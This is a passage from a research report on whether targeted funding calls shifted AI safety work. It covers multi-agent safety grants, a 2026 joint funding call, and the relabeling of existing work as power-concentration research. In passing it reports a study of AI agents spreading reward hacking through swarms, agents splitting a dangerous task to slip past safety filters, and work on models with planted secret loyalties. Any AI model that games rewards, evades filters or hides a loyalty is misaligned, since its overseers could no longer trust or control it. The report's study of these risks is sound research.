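The share almost doubles even though the research hasn't changed. Something similar could easily have happened with the reviews. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* acknowledged that researchers who don't post on the forums where it appears are hard to find. Many people who study interactions among AI systems come from game theory or economics and publish elsewhere. A reader commenting on *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety* had already suggested adding Metagov, an umbrella for several relevant projects, to the section on cooperation.

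The best remedy is to run the same search on both years. The code and candidate links for the 2025 edition are public, so someone could apply its search terms and filters to work from 2023 and 2024. The list of 120 researchers would need care, because a list drawn up in 2025 overrepresents people who were prominent by then and would miss those who worked on the topic in 2023 and then left.

An evaluator can also estimate how much a search missed by comparing it with an independent one. Ecologists use the same method to estimate the size of animal populations:

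estimated total = (papers in search A × papers in search B) ÷ papers in both

If one search finds 40 multi-agent papers, another finds 30, and 20 appear in both, the estimated total is 40 × 30 ÷ 20 = 60. The first search would then have found two thirds of them. Dividing each year's count by the estimated share of that year's papers that the search found would remove much of the effect of search effort. But the estimated total will be too low if both searches tend to find the same well-known papers, as they probably would.

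### Priorities and the people who work on them

Some lists record what experts think researchers should study, and these can change much faster than the research does. *Singapore Consensus* (Tegmark, Mindermann and colleagues, 2025) sets out research priorities after a conference with more than 100 participants from 11 countries. It divides technical safety research into assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems, and controlling systems after deployment.

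*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) added a fourth area, societal resilience, which means preparing society for AI failures and misuse. This is partly a reclassification, because the 2025 document already had sections on societal resilience and on monitoring the wider AI ecosystem in its "control" area. The material grew from about 3 pages to 6, while the main text grew from about 24 pages to 34.

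Multi-agent safety also became more visible. The 2026 document has a section on infrastructure and institutions for AI agents, and its priorities include adversarial tests of several agents working together. A companion report on managing the risks of agents lists "multi-agent stability" as one of its ten principles. Casper and Mindermann attribute the focus on agents to the sharp increase in their use since 2025, which is a background trend rather than an effect of any call for proposals.

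The documents are less useful for the other two areas, structural risk and power concentration, because both documents exclude research on AI policy, which probably rules out much of the work in those areas. If a list of technical priorities omits these topics, that doesn't mean the participants thought them unimportant.

Funders may also influence what such a list contains. Jaan Tallinn, the main donor to SFF, contributed to the 2026 document, and an employee of Schmidt Sciences contributed to the 2025 one. The lists probably influence funders too, since Casper and Mindermann hope their document will inform research funding. A match between a list and a later call for proposals is therefore poor evidence that the call changed researchers' priorities.

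A topic's presence on a list of priorities may even indicate that few people work on it. One purpose of the 2026 meeting was to find areas that need more investment, and Casper and Mindermann describe managing the risks of multi-agent systems as less mature than other parts of the subject. An evaluator could use the priorities to help write a codebook, but would still have to count researchers separately. If the next headcount again finds about 11 FTEs in multi-agent safety, listing the topic as a priority will have had little visible effect on staffing at AI safety organizations.

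## Multi-agent safety and the 2026 joint funding call

Eight of those 11 FTEs are in Vincent Conitzer's group at Carnegie Mellon University, which a targeted grant helped set up in 2021. Funders were paying for multi-agent research five years before the joint call of June 2026. The joint call offers much more money, but its awards come too late to affect any paper published by December 2026. Research on AI agents was also growing fast before the call opened, so the effect of the awards may be hard to detect even in 2028.

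### The earlier grants

The Cooperative AI Foundation, a British charity, funds research on how AI systems cooperate with one another and with people. It started in 2021 with a $15 million commitment from Macroscopic Ventures, according to its 2026 job advertisement, *Chief Executive Officer*. It listed 12 research grants in 2024 and five more in 2025 (Cooperative AI Foundation, 2024, 2025). The 17 grants are worth about $3.7 million at approximate exchange rates.

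| Start of project | Listed grants | Approximate total | Largest grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2 | $0.7 million | Carnegie Mellon, $500,000 |
| 2022 | 0 | none | none |
| 2023 | 5 | $0.9 million | Washington and Berkeley, $450,000 |
| 2024 | 7 | $1.9 million | Stanford, $500,000 |
| 2025, to July | 3 | $0.2 million | Center on Long-Term Risk, £74,344 |

The last row is too low, because the foundation had made four more grants in 2025 that it had not yet published.

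The first two grants helped start laboratories. One went to Conitzer's, which studies the game theory needed for AI agents to avoid catastrophic failures of cooperation. The other, of £166,370, paid for the first postdoc in Jakob Foerster's group at Oxford, which studies how agents learn when the agents around them are learning too. Most of the later grants support single projects, such as one at the University of Michigan to measure the cooperativeness of competing AI agents.

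Not all 17 would count as multi-agent safety under the rule used above for the AI Safety Fund's awards, which requires a risk arising from interactions among AI systems. One Harvard project combines the preferences of many people into a single policy for an AI system, and another uses AI to help humanitarian negotiators. A Stanford project studies how people judge whether agents are helping or hindering each other. Together, those three received about $950,000, a quarter of the total.

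The foundation's grantmaking shrank just as interest in AI agents grew rapidly. It awarded £1.81 million in 2023, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 31 December 2023* (2023), and expected to commit up to £1.57 million to research in 2024 if it received enough good proposals. It received about 350 applications and funded three, for £657,000, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 31 December 2024* (2024). Its grants for the year totalled £1.03 million, including PhD fellowships and smaller items.

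The foundation had trouble finding proposals it wanted to fund. Money doesn't seem to have been the constraint, since the foundation ended 2024 with £2.7 million in reserve. In the first round of its PhD fellowship, it also judged only 30% of the 150 applications to be both relevant and of high quality. For 2025 it wrote more specific descriptions of the research it wanted and added a track for people early in their careers. Since so few fellowship applications met its standard, a large number of applications to the joint call would be poor evidence that many people are ready to do the work.

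Applying may still have changed what some unsuccessful applicants studied, as the Swedish data suggest it can. Outsiders can't check this because the foundation has not published those applicants' names.

### What the joint call offers

The foundation's four partners in the 2026 call are Google DeepMind; Google.org, Google's charitable arm; Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organization; and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder. They opened the call on 11 June with up to $10 million, according to Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026). The maximum is nearly three times the total value of the foundation's 17 listed grants.

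The call is about agents that different people or companies deploy, not teams of agents under a single operator. It has four priority areas:

| Priority area | What the funders want | Example of a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Sandboxes and testbeds | Realistic, repeatable environments for experiments | Building a virtual marketplace in which many agents trade over a long period |
| The science of agent networks | Ways to predict how a group will behave from what its members are like | Finding out whether agents can split up a dangerous task so that no single agent's safety filter catches it |
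| Strengthening agent infrastructure | Stress tests of systems for identity, reputation and commitment | Revoking the ID of an agent that someone has copied |
| Oversight and control | Ways to detect and limit harm across many deployed agents | Tracing a failure back to the agent that started it |

Applicants could request up to $300,000 for exploratory work (Tier 1) or between $300,000 and $1 million for more ambitious work (Tier 2). If every award were at the top of its tier, $10 million would fund between 10 and 33 projects. That could be enough to show up in the publication record. If 20 projects each produced two papers at the large machine-learning conferences, they would add 40 papers, almost as many as the 45 multi-agent safety papers in the three-conference count, which covered eight years.

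One selection criterion used by the Cooperative AI Foundation and its partners is whether a market or coordination failure makes companies unlikely to solve the problem themselves. This should screen out research that industry would have done anyway, but it doesn't screen out research that the applicants would have done with other money. Another criterion, the team's expertise, favors people who already know the subject.

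Applications closed on 8 August, with decisions due in the autumn. The Cooperative AI Foundation's list of blog posts up to 9 September includes no award announcements, and no awards seem to have become public since.

ARIA also has its own program on how AI agents can coordinate securely, called Scaling Trust. Its budget of nearly £50 million is several times larger than the joint call's, and ARIA's *Funded projects* already lists a first group of active teams. One is at the Institute for Decentralized AI, which also won one of the AI Safety Fund's two multi-agent awards, so adding up awards from different funders would overstate how many groups they reached. It is also harder to compare researchers who won money from the joint call with those who didn't, because some who didn't may have ARIA money for similar work.

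### What could have changed by December 2026

NeurIPS, the last large machine-learning conference of the year, usually closes submissions in May, so researchers had normally submitted its 2026 papers before the joint call existed. Preprints appear faster, but still too slowly to reflect the call by early December. A team that heard on 1 October that it had won and started work that day would have had nine weeks to hire people, run experiments and write them up. Many teams would take longer to start. Schmidt Sciences has to confirm the charitable status of some universities outside the United States before it can pay them, which can take up to 90 days.

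A paper that acknowledged funding from the joint call by December 2026 would almost certainly describe research already under way before the grant. It would be better evidence that the grant paid for existing work than that it changed the direction of research.

The announcement could have had an effect much sooner. Researchers had eight weeks to apply, and news of the call reached well beyond the organizations that specialize in AI safety. For example, the University at Albany in the US and the Technion in Israel passed the call on to their researchers in notices titled *Schmidt Sciences and Others* and *Schmidt Sciences*. An economist who saw such a notice in June might have run a small pilot study in July to strengthen an application, and posted it as a preprint by November.

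Other authors may only have borrowed the call's vocabulary. The call repeatedly uses "multi-principal" for settings in which agents answer to different people or companies. If more papers used that term after June, it would suggest that their authors had read the call, but not that they had changed topic. Schmidt Sciences, which manages the applications, has a list of applicants that would help to tell the difference.

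### The trend before the call

AI agents were spreading quickly by the time the funders acted. *AAIF's First Quarter Success Story* (Nalley, 2026) reported that 97 companies had just joined the Agentic AI Foundation, a less than three-month-old industry body for agent infrastructure. The Cooperative AI Foundation wrote in its job advertisement that advanced agents were entering society much sooner than expected.

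Research on agents had taken off too. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, extracted keywords from 80,814 papers at five large AI conferences between 2017 and 2025. Four overlapping keywords about agents grew between 4 and 11 times from 2024 to 2025. The total number of papers also grew, from 14,399 to 19,800, so dividing by that growth (a factor of 1.375) gives the rise in each keyword's share:

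| Keyword | Growth in papers, 2024 to 2025 | Growth in share |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | 4.3 times | 3.1 times |
| Multi-agent system | 4.7 times | 3.4 times |
| Agents | 8.3 times | 6.0 times |
| LLM agents (agents built on large language models) | 11.0 times | 8.0 times |

These increases start from very small numbers. "Agent" went from 12 papers to 51, and the four keywords together account for a little over 150 papers in 2025, less than 1% of the total. Some of the growth may also reflect a change of vocabulary, since researchers had studied multi-agent learning for decades before language models made the word "agent" fashionable. The rise wasn't unusual for a new keyword. Mechanistic interpretability, a safety topic, grew 3.7 times in the same data.

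There are no published yearly figures for multi-agent safety to set beside these, but the totals allow a rough check. If multi-agent safety had kept pace with multi-agent research in general, the number of papers would have followed this formula:

expected papers = papers in 2024 × growth of safety research × growth of the topic's share elsewhere

The number of safety papers at the three conferences roughly doubled from 2024 to 2025. If the multi-agent share of those papers grew 3.4-fold, the figure for "multi-agent system", there should be 2 × 3.4 = 6.8 multi-agent safety papers in 2025 for each one in 2024. Safety papers then rose by about another third in 2026, which would bring the 6.8 to about 9 if the topic's share stayed the same. Each 2024 paper therefore implies about 17 over the three years (1 + 6.8 + 9).

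The three-conference count includes only 45 multi-agent safety papers across all eight years. To match the 17-fold growth in multi-agent research outside safety, even three papers in 2024 would have had to grow to 51, so the topic can have kept pace only if the conferences accepted at most two that year. If its share in 2024 was the eight-year average of 1.9%, they accepted about seven, and multi-agent safety grew much more slowly than the research outside safety. In that case, there was no extra growth within safety for targeted grants to explain.

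This comparison is crude because it mixes data from five conferences with data from three, and keyword matches with a language model's judgments. A different agent keyword would also change the result. But all 45 papers can serve as a baseline for the joint call, because even the 2026 papers come from conferences that closed submissions before June.

The background trend may be stronger by the time papers from the joint call start to appear. Khanbayov and Kurban devised a set of signs that a topic is about to surge, such as rapid recent growth at several conferences, and agent research shows all of them for a surge in 2026 to 2028. The signs aren't very reliable. Of the 71 topics that showed them in 2022, only 19 (27%) had at least tripled by 2025, compared with 13.5% of all the topics tested. Still, an evaluator should be prepared for a surge that would have happened without the grants.

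The call's narrow focus may make its effect easier to measure. The funders note that most multi-agent systems today are teams of agents under one operator, and they asked for research on agents with different operators. If the awards influence what researchers study, the number of papers on agents with different operators should grow faster after 2026 than the number on single-operator teams. A general boom in agent research would probably increase both, though not necessarily equally, because companies are also starting to deploy agents that deal with other companies' agents.

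### Who paid for four papers

Acknowledgments are a less reliable record of funding for research by a funder's or company's own staff than for research on outside grants, because staff may have no reason to acknowledge their salaries. Tracing the money therefore also requires checking authors' employers and funders' accounts. Four papers from the past two years show what these records can establish.

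*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, by Hammond and colleagues, is the clearest case of targeted funding. Hammond was the Cooperative AI Foundation's research director, and the foundation lists the report among its own projects. The foundation planned to launch the report in 2024 but released it in February 2025, which shows how long even an in-house project can take. Not all the funding behind the report was targeted, because many of its authors worked elsewhere.

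*Collective Cooperative Intelligence*, which was forthcoming in the journal PNAS at the end of 2024, also received targeted funding. The foundation lists it as an output of a €172,000 grant to Wolfram Barfuss at the University of Bonn for research on when learning agents start to cooperate without being designed to. A strict coder might not count the paper as safety research.

"Distributional AGI Safety" considers the possibility that very capable AI will first emerge from networks of specialized agents rather than from one powerful system. It is Google DeepMind research, so company money paid for at least part of it. DeepMind later co-funded the joint call. An evaluator should record that funding separately, because offering grants to outsiders is a different decision from paying in-house researchers.

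The newest of the four is Sumer Vaid's *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, from 23 November 2026. Vaid found that AI agents pick up cheating from one another. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

| Paper | Evidence about funding | Category |
|---|---|---|
| *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* | The foundation employed the lead author and ran the project | Targeted |
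| *Collective Cooperative Intelligence* | The foundation lists it as an output of a grant | Targeted |
| "Distributional AGI Safety" | Google DeepMind's own research | Other (company) |
| Vaid's study of cheating | No funder established | Unknown |

Vaid's study is the only one of the four that came out after the joint call opened. It includes 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents, which would have been very hard to plan, run and write up within weeks of an autumn award. The June announcement came early enough to have influenced the study, but so did the spread of AI agents, and the dates fit both explanations equally well.

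None of these four papers could have depended on an award from the 2026 call, although a count by topic would show growing interest in multi-agent safety across a charity, a university and a company. The two targeted papers also don't show that the money changed anyone's topic.

### Did the money follow the trend or help to create it?

The dates are consistent with funders following the trend. Agent keywords surged in 2025, companies rushed to join an industry body for agents in early 2026, and the joint call opened that June. In the call, the funders cite the growing use of agents as the reason for the research. They also trace the ideas to Marvin Minsky's work in 1986, decades before the call. If researchers and companies were already turning to agents, larger funders would probably have noticed without a small charity's help.

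But the Cooperative AI Foundation had been trying to interest those funders for some time. In its 2023 accounts, it said it would present cooperative AI to other funders as a promising opportunity and help them find the best work in the field. Two of the joint call's partners also had a personal connection through Thore Graepel, a Google DeepMind researcher who joined the foundation's board in October 2025, according to the foundation's *Thore Graepel Joins Board of Trustees*.

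The foundation's early grants also helped build groups that could compete for larger sums. Conitzer's laboratory makes up most of the multi-agent category in the 2025 headcount, and Arb Research lists people from it under "Multi-agent first". The research agenda for the joint call cites work by both Conitzer and Foerster. Foerster's group is also training newcomers, including one of the students in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Announcing the 2026 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows*.

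Several facts weaken some of this evidence. The foundation helped write the agenda, so it isn't surprising that the agenda cites the foundation's grantees. Conitzer and Foerster were already experts on multi-agent systems when they got their grants. The foundation says the Oxford grant helped the laboratory grow faster, not that it changed the laboratory's direction. The foundation also didn't need to persuade DeepMind to take an interest, since Graepel had co-written two of the papers that launched cooperative AI as a field.

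The surge in agents probably explains better than the early grants why the larger funding arrived in 2026. The foundation was already planning to court other funders for 2024, but the joint call came only after the surge. The early grants may better explain why specialized groups were ready to apply.

Dated records could test both explanations, and the most useful would be each larger funder's first internal proposal for the joint call. A proposal from early 2026 that cited the spread of agents would suggest that the trend led to the call, while one from 2024 that cited the foundation's grantees or its draft report on multi-agent risks would suggest that the earlier grants did. Applicants' publication dates would also help. If most applicants first wrote about multi-agent safety in 2025 or later and had no connection to the foundation, the trend is the more likely cause. If many took up the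 topic only after receiving a grant or fellowship from the foundation or attending one of its summer schools, the earlier funding probably played a larger role.

That last check should cover all the applicants, not just the winners. The foundation is helping to choose the winners and could favor people it already knows, even if they make up a small part of the field.

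## Power concentration and the problem of relabeled work

Checking what applicants published before a funding call also helps show whether their funded projects are new. This check matters most for power concentration, because lawyers, economists, journalists and computer scientists were studying monopolies, mass surveillance and the security of AI models long before AI safety funders took an interest. They can describe much of that work as research on power concentration without changing it. Of four grantees from a 2024 call, one seems to have started something new, two extended their existing work, and one comes close to having only renamed existing work.

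### Two calls, two years apart

The Future of Life Institute's 2024 call for proposals, *How to mitigate AI-driven power concentration*, offered up to $4 million for projects to keep AI from putting too much power in a few hands. The institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, eventually funded 13 projects. Longview Philanthropy followed in 2026 with twelve priority areas, including autonomous weapons, mass surveillance and AI that obeys the law.

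| | Future of Life Institute | Longview Philanthropy |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Reviews on 30 July and 31 October 2024 | Applications closed on 2 July 2026 |
| Money | $1 million to $4 million in total, and probably $100,000 to $500,000 per project | No total given; typically $100,000 to $2 million a year per project |
| Length | Up to three years | Typically 6 to 18 months |
| Applicants | Nonprofits, civil society groups and academics | Also companies, and individuals who want career funding |
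| Project description | Up to 8 pages | 300 words |
| Awards | 13 projects | None public by early December 2026, as far as searches show |

The largest confirmed award is $1,661,750, listed in the Future of Life Institute's grant record *OpenMined Foundation* (2025). That is more than three times the most the institute had expected to give any one project. Two other records, *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* (2025) and *Formation Research* (2025), list grants of $315,975 and $80,300. The three grants total $2.06 million, so if the institute kept to its ceiling on total funding, the other ten projects shared at most $1.94 million.

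When the Future of Life Institute announced the 13 projects, it wrote that it had released the call "last fall", but it began reviewing applications on 30 July 2024. An evaluator who dated the call to autumn would wrongly treat work from August 2024 as older than the call.

The institute also wrote that it initially aimed to learn who was working on the problem and how, and to fund promising projects. A call with that goal will attract people who already work on the topic, and funding them is consistent with it. But their projects are evidence of a change in direction only if something about the work changed.

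### How to test for relabeling

Relabeling is hard to spot in a list of grants because the summaries usually describe each project in terms of the funder's goals. Comparing the project with the applicant's earlier outputs, methods and staff works better.

| | New work | Extended work | Renamed work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier outputs | Nothing on this question | Related outputs, but not this one | The same output, already planned or under way |
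| Methods | The team has to learn or hire for them | Familiar methods, applied to a different problem | The same methods, applied to the same problem |
| Staff | People new to the topic | Mostly the same people, perhaps with additions | The same people doing the same jobs |

A law professor who has written about emergency powers for ten years would be renaming existing work if they sent a funder the outline of a half-finished book under the title "AI-enabled coups". They would be extending that work if they used the same legal methods to ask what happens when AI agents replace the officials who could refuse an unlawful order. If they hired a computer scientist to test whether AI agents refuse such orders, most of the project would be new.

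Before comparing a team's funded project with its previous one, coders should remove the funder's vocabulary from the texts, for example by replacing "power concentration" with "the risk" throughout. Some resemblance is normal, since most scientists who answer targeted calls already work close to the topic, as Myers found at NIH. It therefore helps to know how much a team's projects usually differ from one another. If a group has changed its question with every grant for a decade, one more change is weak evidence that the latest funder influenced its work.

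The comparison should start on the day the call opened, not the day of the award. An evaluator who starts at the award would count any change prompted by the call as part of the earlier work. Even the opening date can be too late if the funder discussed the call with likely applicants beforehand.

Relabeling affects some records more than others. If a team uses the funder's terms in its proposal but its usual terms in its papers, grant records will show growth in power concentration research, but a keyword search of papers won't. If the team also retitles its papers, both will show growth. A real shift in research can also be missed, for example if a legal scholar starts studying how AI could help a president ignore the courts but still calls the subject constitutional law.

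### Four grantees from the 2024 call

OpenMined builds software that lets people learn from data they can't copy. Its award pays for a proof of concept in which news organizations and other data providers keep their content on their own systems, process queries there and are paid for each query. The providers would keep control of material that AI companies want for training.

OpenMined had been working on the underlying methods for years. The Sloan Foundation's *Open Collective Foundation* (2021) describes a $648,000 grant supporting OpenMined's tools for studying sensitive datasets without moving them. Andrew Trask was the investigator on both that grant and the one from the 2024 call. OpenMined was already offering code for remote execution, which runs a calculation where the data are stored, and for federated learning, which trains a model on data that stay in many places.

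A third funder, Open Philanthropy, paid for related tools. *OpenMined Software for AI Audits* describes its $6 million grant for software that gives outside researchers and auditors access to advanced AI systems while protecting privacy and trade secrets. Open Philanthropy classed that grant under risks from advanced AI, while the Sloan Foundation classed its own under the economics of science and technology.

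The new project is best described as "extended" work. The investigator and the central method are the same, but the earlier grants don't mention news publishers or payments for queries. If OpenMined's code from before July 2024 already included a payment system for data providers, or a plan to build one, "renamed" would be more accurate.

Formation Research is a small organization that Alfie Lamerton founded to study lock-in. Its award covers a model to forecast lock-in, threat models (accounts of how lock-in might happen), possible interventions, and an evaluation framework and benchmark for AI systems. Lamerton had already asked for money for the forecast, framework and benchmark in *Minimising Lock-In Risk*, a crowdfunding proposal on Manifund. The proposal mentions a £4,000 grant from September 2024, so he must have written it that month or later.

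Lamerton's forum posts, under the username alamerton, show when the topic changed. In 2024 they were about in-context learning, a language model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its instructions. The last of these appeared on 30 September, and the next seven posts, from March and April 2025, are all about lock-in or the organization. One of the seven, a benchmark, appeared on 13 March, almost four months before the institute published the award.

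Formation Research had a plan and probably a first version of the benchmark before the award date, but it is less clear whether the project began before the call opened. The first dated sign of the lock-in project is from September 2024, when the call had been open for at least a month, so the call could have influenced Lamerton's choice of topic. The institute may also have told the winners well before July 2025, in which case its money could have paid for some of the work posted in March. The project is best classified as "extended", though with less confidence than OpenMined's.

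The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research nonprofit, planned to use its award to run its own call for research on tamper-resistant safeguards, which stay in place when someone retrains a model whose weights are public. This work relates to power concentration because better safeguards would make it less dangerous to publish model weights, and publishing them could spread power more widely. The danger is that people can strip the safeguards out of published models and misuse them.

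The argument is reasonable, and the institute had listed safe open release among its topics. But the AI Safety Fund (AISF) also asked for tamper-resistant models in a biosecurity call, and it listed a paper on tamper-resistant safeguards as relevant reading. A team could propose the same experiments to both funders under different headings by changing only the first paragraph.

According to the institute's summary, the CAIS project builds on previous work, which makes it the closest of the four to relabeled work. That verdict is uncertain because the grant pays for a call, not directly for experiments, and running the call may have been new for CAIS. To judge the research itself, an evaluator would have to apply the test to whoever wins money from CAIS.

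The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, a magazine best known for covering nuclear weapons, received money for articles on how AI developers gain influence. The grant led to *The AI Power Trip* (2025), a year-long series that the magazine announced on 6 October 2025, three months after the institute published the award. The series also covers AI developers' growing control of energy resources, a topic the institute's grant summary doesn't mention. It looks like new work, since the magazine presented it as a new project and credited the institute's support. But the magazine might have run some of these stories anyway, and the reporters may have covered AI companies elsewhere.

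| Grantee | Verdict | Confidence | What could change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenMined | Extended | Moderate | Code or plans from before July 2024 that include payments to data providers |
| Formation Research | Extended | Low to moderate | Notes showing whether Lamerton chose lock-in before the call opened |
| Center for AI Safety | Renamed | Low | The earlier work of the researchers whom CAIS funds |
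| *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* | New | Moderate | Earlier plans for the series, or similar earlier articles by the same reporters |

The dollar totals depend heavily on the verdict about OpenMined. Of the $2.06 million that went to OpenMined, Formation Research and the *Bulletin*, 15% paid for new work. If an evaluator decided that OpenMined's payment system was different enough to count as new, the figure would rise to 96%. As with grants that are hard to categorize, the evaluator should publish both numbers.

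### When a new label is fair

Applicants may have good reasons to relabel existing work, because one technique can serve several aims. Software that lets an auditor examine an AI system without copying it protects trade secrets, helps safety researchers, and could also help a legislature check how a government uses AI. Longview Philanthropy asks for privacy-preserving auditing systems for that last purpose. If OpenMined offered its existing audit software, it could honestly describe it as a defense against power concentration.

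A grant can also sustain a project that would otherwise have stopped. When Lamerton asked for a year's support on Manifund, the only organizational funding he listed was £4,000. If no other money had come, the $80,300 from the Future of Life Institute could have funded a year of research on lock-in that would not otherwise have happened. In that case, the grant would have added research without changing the project's direction.

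This defense needs evidence that the money was about to run out. It is stronger for a one-person organization than for OpenMined, which had also received $6 million for related software. Bank balances, job offers and rejected applications would help settle this, and grantees could share them with an evaluator in confidence.

A grant's effect also depends on how likely the work was to stop without it. Suppose a funder supports three renamed projects of equal size, each with a one-in-three chance of ending without the grant. On average, the funder has added one project's worth of research, though a list of awards shows three, and none of the researchers has changed topic. That might satisfy a funder who mainly wants more research, but not one who wants to change what people study.

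The new label may itself affect what people research. A paper on tamper resistance that explains the link to power concentration could reach political scientists who don't read papers on fine-tuning. If some of them take up the subject, the label has helped change the field. The evidence for this would be the political scientists' new work, not the renamed paper.

### What the wording of a call can do

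Longview Philanthropy seems to have anticipated relabeling. Most of its areas already have active research communities, and it wants to push them to take the consequences of continued AI progress seriously. It asks applicants to focus on extreme power concentration rather than adjacent issues such as AI safety, existing inequality or technology policy in general. It says each proposal should address a specific way AI could concentrate power, or a defense against it.

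A call for proposals could reduce relabeling by requiring applicants to explain how their work bears on power concentration, a connection they might otherwise leave vague. For example, an economist planning a study of wages would have to say how falling wages could help a small group gain lasting control. The economist might realize that the important question is what happens when a government gets most of its revenue from AI companies and no longer depends on taxpayers. The study would need different data, so the call would have changed the research before anyone received money.

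But the economist could also keep the study of wages and add a paragraph about despotism, which takes little effort when the project description is only 300 words long. Reviewers can judge from a description that short whether the applicant understands the problem, but not whether the work differs from what the applicant was already doing. The Future of Life Institute asked for up to eight pages and a separate statement about previous work, which gives an evaluator much more to compare. It also warned against proposals that relied on existing remedies without addressing problems specific to AI.

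The wording probably guards against relabeled work better in some of Longview's areas than in others. For autonomous weapons, Longview says it is less interested in several established subjects, including compliance with humanitarian law, human control of today's weapons and crisis escalation. It is more interested in how future weapons could let fewer people control an army. A specialist in humanitarian law would have to change their research question, because adding a paragraph on power concentration wouldn't hide the mismatch.

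For mass surveillance, Longview asks for draft laws, transparency rules, and alternatives that protect privacy. Human-rights groups have long worked on related problems. The Human Rights Foundation's *HRF Announces Support for Projects Advancing AI for Individual Rights* describes a program that exposes autocrats' use of AI for repression and supports AI tools for dissidents. Such groups could answer the call with fewer changes to their plans, especially since Longview accepts defenses that aren't specific to AI. If the call's wording affects how often groups rename existing projects, renamed projects should be rarer among the weapons awards than among the surveillance awards.

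Once there are awards, an evaluator could compare three sets of texts from each grantee: outputs from before the call, the proposal, and outputs from a year or so after the award. If the proposal differs from the earlier work but the later outputs don't, the change was limited to the proposal. The warning sign is a return to the team's earlier work, rather than any departure from the proposal, because Longview expects many grantees to change course as they learn. Even a return to earlier work may follow a real change, as it did among the British grantees.

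The career track needs a different comparison. Longview expects to pay for about three months in a typical case, which might let a professor teach less or a former official study how governments use AI. Many recipients will publish nothing in that time, so the evaluator would have to look at what they work on a year or two later and find out whether they had already decided to move into this work before they applied.

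### Work that paper counts miss

Few of the projects from the 2024 call would appear in a count of machine-learning papers. Of nine project summaries published by the Future of Life Institute, only two describe the kind of result that machine-learning conferences usually accept. They are Formation Research's benchmark and a set of simulations at Mila, a Canadian AI institute, for testing defenses against AI-driven manipulation of public debate.

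Most of the rest proposed other kinds of work. The newsrooms CalMatters and The Markup planned to investigate who controls AI development and to extend an existing tool to track AI companies' lobbying and campaign contributions. The Institute for Security and Technology and the Institute for Law & AI set out to write a framework for US agencies on how national security should affect antitrust decisions about AI. Another team is developing an index of how AI enables power concentration under different types of government.

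Even Formation Research has published much of its thinking informally. Lamerton set out the organization's threat models in a forum post, *Here Are The Pathways*, and posted the benchmark on a website for sharing models and datasets. A search of conference proceedings could therefore miss a project that had produced several of the things it promised.

An evaluator could keep a list of these outputs, with the date, type and authors of each. The evaluator can also apply difference-in-differences to journalism, by comparing how much the share of articles about the power of AI companies grew at a funded magazine with how much it grew at similar magazines without a grant.

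Whether an investigative article counts as AI safety research depends on the codebook. Leaving journalism out would misrepresent what this funder chose to support, both through the 2024 call and outside it. The Future of Life Institute's *Bureau of Investigative Journalism* (2026) describes a further $487,000 for reporting on AI, including the relationship between large technology companies and governments. The institute published that grant in July 2026, a year after the call's awards. It is safer to report articles and research papers separately, because a combined total would be hard to interpret.

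### Growth from outside the two calls

Interest in power concentration was also growing for reasons with little visible connection to either call. Much of it traces to Forethought, a research group in Oxford that started about the same time as Formation Research. Tom Davidson and colleagues at Forethought wrote a report on how a small group could use AI to carry out a coup, partly through secret loyalties.

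The report changed what Formation Research works on. In *Why Formation Research is working on secret loyalties*, Lamerton says he heard Davidson discuss the report on a podcast, then drafted a plan to build a model with a secret loyalty and test ways to detect it. People at Forethought, who were looking for someone to do technical work on the subject, put him in touch with other researchers. After a six-week pilot and a few more months, the project produced what Lamerton describes as the first models built to study secret loyalties.

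Lamerton credits Forethought's report, advice from colleagues, and his own comparison of which problems were important, tractable and neglected. He doesn't mention the Future of Life Institute's call. This is one person's recollection, and the institute's grant may have paid for the time he needed to look for a better project. Still, it is unusually direct evidence about why someone changed topic, and it suggests that a piece of research was the cause.

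Forethought also sought people who wanted to reduce the risk of AI-enabled coups or extreme power concentration. Its *Expression of interest (power concentration)* offered them funding, expert advice and help setting up projects. Forethought was looking for expertise in national security, antitrust and democratic decline, among other subjects. Applications closed on 1 February 2026, five months before the deadline for Longview's call.

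| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| By 30 July 2024 | The Future of Life Institute's call opens |
| September 2024 | Lamerton receives £4,000 for Formation Research |
| 2025 | 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice, begins to rank extreme power concentration as the second most pressing problem |
| 8 July 2025 | The Future of Life Institute publishes awards from its call |
| By 1 February 2026 | Forethought has published its report on coups and is recruiting |
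| 2 July 2026 | Longview's call closes |

Longview's call therefore can't have caused the earlier growth. Its other grants could have, so an evaluator would need to check who had been paying for Forethought's research. The dates don't rule out an influence from the Future of Life Institute, whose call opened before all the other events in the table.

Some signs of growth are harder to classify. *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning*, a research note, discusses how to stop attackers from using corrupted training data to give AI systems secret loyalties, and credits Forethought and others with drawing attention to the risk. Lamerton, who was new to the subject in 2024, now has a mentor profile at MATS, a program that trains AI safety researchers. The profile, *Alfie Lamerton*, lists his work on coups and power concentration under technical governance and structural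 risk, so a count that relied on those labels could assign him to a different target area.

Larger foundations are also paying for work close to the topic. The Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* lists $500,000 awards to groups working on civil liberties, harms from AI, and public debate about AI policy. The announced grants total more than four times the ceiling of the 2024 call. Some of these groups could well publish on surveillance or corporate power in 2027, when work from Longview's first grantees starts to appear.

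Anyone who assesses Longview's awards will need to ask when and why each winner first took up the subject. For example, if Formation Research won money to continue its experiments on secret loyalties, the project would count as extended work, because Lamerton had already changed topic after Forethought's report.

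## Structural risk and the problem of moving definitions

Lamerton's MATS profile lists his work on AI-enabled coups under structural risk, but others use that term more narrowly or prefer a different one. None of the counts of papers and researchers above has a category for structural risk, so they can't show whether research on it has grown or shrunk since 2024. The only large targeted program old enough to have published results, a British one, made 20 awards, of which at most seven seem to fit a narrow definition of structural risk.

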